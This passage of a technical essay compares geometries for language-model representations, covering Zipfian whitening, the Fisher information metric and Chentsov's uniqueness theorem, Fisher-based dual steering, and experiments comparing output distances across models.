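| Vectors | Unprocessed | Whitened, equal weights | Whitened, frequency weights |
|---|---|---|---|
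| GloVe | 46.2 | 52.2 | 66.9 |
| Word2vec | 57.0 | 56.0 | 66.5 |
| BERT-base | 63.8 | 60.5 | 64.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 60.8 | 61.3 | 65.6 |

GloVe and word2vec store one vector per word. BERT and RoBERTa compute a new vector for each occurrence, so common words contribute more vectors and ordinary whitening already weights words by frequency. Yokoi and colleagues divided each vector by its word's frequency to imitate equal word weights.

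They also measured how evenly the variance of a set of word vectors is spread over all directions, and checked whether this evenness predicts the STS-B score. The rank correlation was 0.90 with frequency weights and −0.21 with equal weights.

This is real predictive success, since the metric doesn't use the human ratings. But better angles may not explain it. Frequency-weighted whitening also makes the vectors of rare, informative words longer, so "isotropy" counts for more than "the" in a sentence average. And the method doesn't single out one metric. Scores improved further when Yokoi and colleagues took the frequencies from the evaluation data, so the best weights depend on the task.

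### How far does a step move the predictions?

The Fisher information metric measures a small step in the context vector by how much the step changes the model's predicted distribution.

To derive it for a softmax model, write N(λ) for the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so that log p(y | x) = λ·γ(y) − N(λ). If the context vector moves from λ to λ + δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is

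N(λ + δ) − N(λ) − δ·(average token vector at λ),

where the average weights each token by its current probability. The gradient of N is this same average, so the first-order terms cancel. The second derivative of N is the covariance matrix of the token vectors under the current prediction. For small steps, therefore,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = Cov[γ(y)] for y drawn from p(y | x).

The quantity δᵀFδ is the variance of the logit change δ·γ(y) when y is drawn from the model's current next-token distribution. A step that raises the logits of all likely tokens equally has almost no length, because the softmax cancels the shared increase.

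In the toy model, the context (0, 0) gives each of the four words a probability of 0.25, and F = diag(0.25, 0.25). At (2, 1), female words have a total probability of 0.88 and French words 0.73, and F is about diag(0.105, 0.197). A small step towards "female" therefore changes the predictions less at (2, 1), where female words are already likely, than at (0, 0).

The metric is invariant because KL divergences depend only on predictions. In an equivalent model, F becomes AFAᵀ and δ becomes A⁻ᵀδ, which leaves δᵀFδ unchanged.

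### Chentsov's theorem

KL divergence is one of many ways to measure the difference between two predictions. The best argument for the Fisher metric is Nikolai Chentsov's uniqueness theorem.

Suppose a small step changes the probability p(y) of each token y by u(y). The squared Fisher length of the step is the sum of u(y)²/p(y) over all tokens. Now suppose "reine" is split into two spellings, and the model always divides the word's probability equally between them. The spelling carries no information about the context, so the split shouldn't affect how different two predictions are. The split leaves the Fisher length unchanged, because the term u²/p becomes 2 · (u/2)²/(p/2) = u²/p. The ordinary Euclidean metric on probabilities fails this test, because u² becomes 2 · (u/2)² = u²/2.

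Chentsov's theorem says that, up to a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only Riemannian metric (a smoothly varying inner product for small steps) that passes this test for every such split and every finite number of outcomes. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, sketches the proof:

1. When all outcomes are equally likely, they are interchangeable, so the squared length of a step must be a constant times the sum of the u².
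2. Any distribution with rational probabilities becomes uniform after a suitable split. For example, splitting the first outcome of (2/3, 1/3) in two gives three equally likely outcomes. Invariance under splits then determines the metric there too.
3. Continuity extends the formula to all other distributions.

The theorem provides independent support because it doesn't involve concepts or right angles. The Fisher metric also avoids a weakness of the causal inner product, whose angles change when extra tokens share the vector of "reine". If the duplicates only divide up that word's probability, the Fisher metric doesn't change.

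The assumptions behind Chentsov's theorem still matter. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) gives a version for finite sample spaces, in which a single continuous rule has to cover all statistical models on those spaces. A researcher studying one language model might not need a rule that general. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) notes that one version of the theorem leaves open whether an individual model has another natural metric. It also argues that full invariance may be too much to require for exponential families, a class of distributions that includes softmax models with fixed token vectors.

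### A different metric for every context

Chentsov's theorem picks out one metric on predictions, but that metric gives a different inner product at every point in the context space. In the toy model, the steps (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular at (0, 0) but about 108 degrees apart at (2, 1). A single heatmap of angles between concepts can't show how the angles change from point to point.

The Fisher metric F measures context steps, so its inverse measures the token arrows that pair with them. At the zero vector, every logit is 0 and all tokens are equally likely, so F is the equally weighted covariance of the token vectors. The inverse of F at that point equals the causal inner product with D = I. In the toy model, both are diag(4, 4).

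At (2, 1), however, the inverse of F is about diag(9.5, 5.1). The cosine between the arrows from "king" to "queen" and from "king" to "reine" is 0.71 at (0, 0) and 0.81 at (2, 1).

The zero vector is an odd place to measure a language model. If the model ends in RMSNorm, with the gains folded into the token vectors, every context vector has length √d, so no text produces the zero vector. Its prediction also depends on how the model is set up. If each token has a bias equal to the logarithm of its frequency, the zero vector predicts those frequencies, and F is the covariance used in Zipfian whitening. Choosing token weights is therefore the same as choosing a reference prediction at which to evaluate the Fisher metric.

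A researcher who needs a single metric could average F over many texts. The average would keep the invariance, but it would again depend on which texts the researcher samples.

### Steering with the Fisher metric

Kiho Park and Victor Veitch, who helped introduce the causal inner product, have since moved to the Fisher metric. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that two context vectors should count as close when they produce similar predictions. They also criticise the earlier practice of judging a steering vector by log-odds, because steering can leave the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged while both words lose probability to other tokens.

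Their method, dual steering, starts from a probe β for a concept. Since β is a reading vector, they compute F for the current prediction, solve Fv = β, and move the context vector a short step along v instead of adding β directly. They then recompute F and repeat. The causal inner product would use the same fixed matrix at every step.

They prove that if a context vector raises the probe's reading to a chosen value with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original prediction, then the average predicted token vector must have moved along β. If the probe also gives the concept's probability exactly, and the predictions factor into the concept and the rest, then this context vector keeps the rest, which the concept shouldn't affect, as close to the original as the chosen reading allows. For example, steering from male to female would ideally move probability from "father" to "mother"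 and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged.

Park and colleagues compared dual steering with adding β in the language model Gemma-3-4B and the image–text model MetaCLIP-2. In one example, the text ended with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and they tried to make the next verb third-person. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". During the shift, adding β gave much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to". Across the concepts they tested, dual steering consistently preserved off-target predictions better.

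But simple addition often did well when the vector was a difference between average context vectors. Such a difference is already a displacement, so it needs no conversion. Dual steering still kept the ranking of unrelated tokens more stable than addition did.

The claim to uniqueness is weaker in practice because F is close to singular when a model is nearly certain of the next token. At the toy context (10, 1), its entry for gender is about 0.00005. If a model gives almost all its probability to "father" and "uncle", F contains almost no information about the direction from "father" to "mother", and Fv = β may have no usable solution. Park and colleagues therefore replace F with F + αI, where α = 0.005. The added term is the Euclidean metric in the stored coordinates, and it has the most effect when the model is most certain.

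Picozzi measured the effect of such a term in Pythia-410M under random changes of coordinates. Transforming the added metric along with the activations reproduced the original step almost exactly. Using a new identity matrix in the new coordinates instead changed the step by a median of 123% of its length. Picozzi therefore treats the added metric as a modelling choice and only the undamped geometry as canonical.

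### Comparing whole predictions

One can extend the Fisher metric to earlier layers by tracing how a small change in an activation affects the final context vector. Picozzi tested this at three depths in 11 models. The measured KL divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted value, with a median ratio of 1.00. Calculus guarantees this agreement for small enough steps, so the result mainly shows that the steps were small enough.

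In a harder test, Picozzi switched off one active feature of a sparse autoencoder in each of 303 cases. The effect predicted by the Fisher metric had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual change in the output, compared with 0.896 for the feature's activation strength. The Fisher metric therefore predicts well how much an edit will disturb a model's output, which is what it is designed to measure.

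For large differences, one can skip the activations and compare predictions directly. The Fisher–Rao distance between two next-token distributions p and q is

2 arccos(Σ √(p(y)q(y))), with the sum running over all tokens.

The distance between two predictions is 0 when they are identical and π, its largest value, when they have no token in common. The toy contexts (0, 0) and (2, 1) are 0.98 apart in both the original and the sheared model.

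Picozzi's September 2026 paper contrasts this distance with the geometry of activations. It uses the familiar argument from invertible changes of coordinates to prove that behaviour doesn't determine that geometry. Picozzi then multiplied the middle-layer activations of several models by random matrices whose condition numbers, the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest, went up to 10,000. Agreement between models fell by 10% on one common measure of activation similarity and by 15% on another. Agreement between their output distances stayed the same to machine precision, as it had to, because the outputs hadn't changed.

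The comparison across models is more informative, because its result isn't guaranteed. Picozzi gave 200 beginnings of sentences from Wikipedia to ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models. Picozzi then computed the distance between every two texts in each model and checked whether different models ranked the pairs in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.88 for output distances, 0.62 for cosine distances in a middle layer and 0.61 for cosine distances in the last layer. Output distances agreed more than cosine distances in all 29 pairs of models. Their agreement stayed at about 0.9 in a check that compared only predictions of the next byte of text, so it isn't an accident of vocabulary.

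This supports using outputs to compare models, but not the Fisher metric in particular. In another comparison, agreement was 0.952 for Fisher–Rao distance, 0.947 for Jensen–Shannon divergence, 0.935 for total variation and 0.892 for Euclidean distance between probabilities. Picozzi prefers Fisher–Rao because of Chentsov's theorem, not these scores.

| Metric | Invariant? | Unique? | Independent support | Successful predictions |
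|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal inner product | Yes, for a fixed vocabulary and diverse contexts | No; depends on D and on token weights | Weak; it requires the right angles | Few that don't follow from the formula |
| Activation whitening | Yes, for the same texts | No; depends on the texts | Strong for erasure only | Better sentence similarity in two models |
| Zipfian whitening | Yes, for the same weights and diverse contexts | No; depends on the corpus | Moderate; it reflects how often words occur | Much better sentence similarity |
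| Fisher metric | Yes | Yes, up to scale, but only without damping | Strong, from Chentsov's theorem | Accurate for changes in output |

### Are similar predictions similar in meaning?

The Fisher metric has the best claim to be canonical, but only as a measure of how distinguishable predictions are. Many interpretability claims are about similarity of meaning, so using the metric to support them requires a further argument that similar predictions indicate similar meanings.

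One argument for measuring distance by a model's predictions is that if two context vectors produce the same predictions, the difference between them can't affect the next word. Predictions over many contexts also carry a lot of information about a text. Picozzi described each text by its output distances from 40 reference texts and trained a classifier to recognise which of eight topics it was about. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the model it was trained on and 66% on other models, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

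A single next-token prediction can miss most of a text's meaning. "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" mean different things, but both make "Paris" likely. Conversely, an English sentence and its French translation have the same meaning, though the words that follow them will mostly differ. In the toy model, the contexts (0, 10) and (0, −10) both leave gender open and differ only in language, yet their Fisher–Rao distance is 3.11, almost the maximum.

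Picozzi's data suggest this is a serious problem for ordinary text. Averaged over models, the output distances had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with distances from a sentence encoder, a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. For prompts whose next token answers a factual question, the correlation was 0.44, or 0.23 after controlling for the prompts' shared wording. The encoder is an imperfect standard because its distances are cosines. But the contrast makes sense if predictions reflect meaning mainly when the next word depends on it, so it might work better to compare predictions after a well-chosen question or over longer continuations.

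The Fisher–Rao distance also ignores how similar tokens are, and longer continuations wouldn't solve this problem. If one context makes the model certain that the next token is "king", another "queen" and a third "toaster", all three contexts are the same distance from one another. Picozzi acknowledges that describing a shift from one set of tokens to an entirely different set requires an additional metric on the tokens. A metric that puts "king" closer to "queen" than to "toaster" can't come from Chentsov's theorem.
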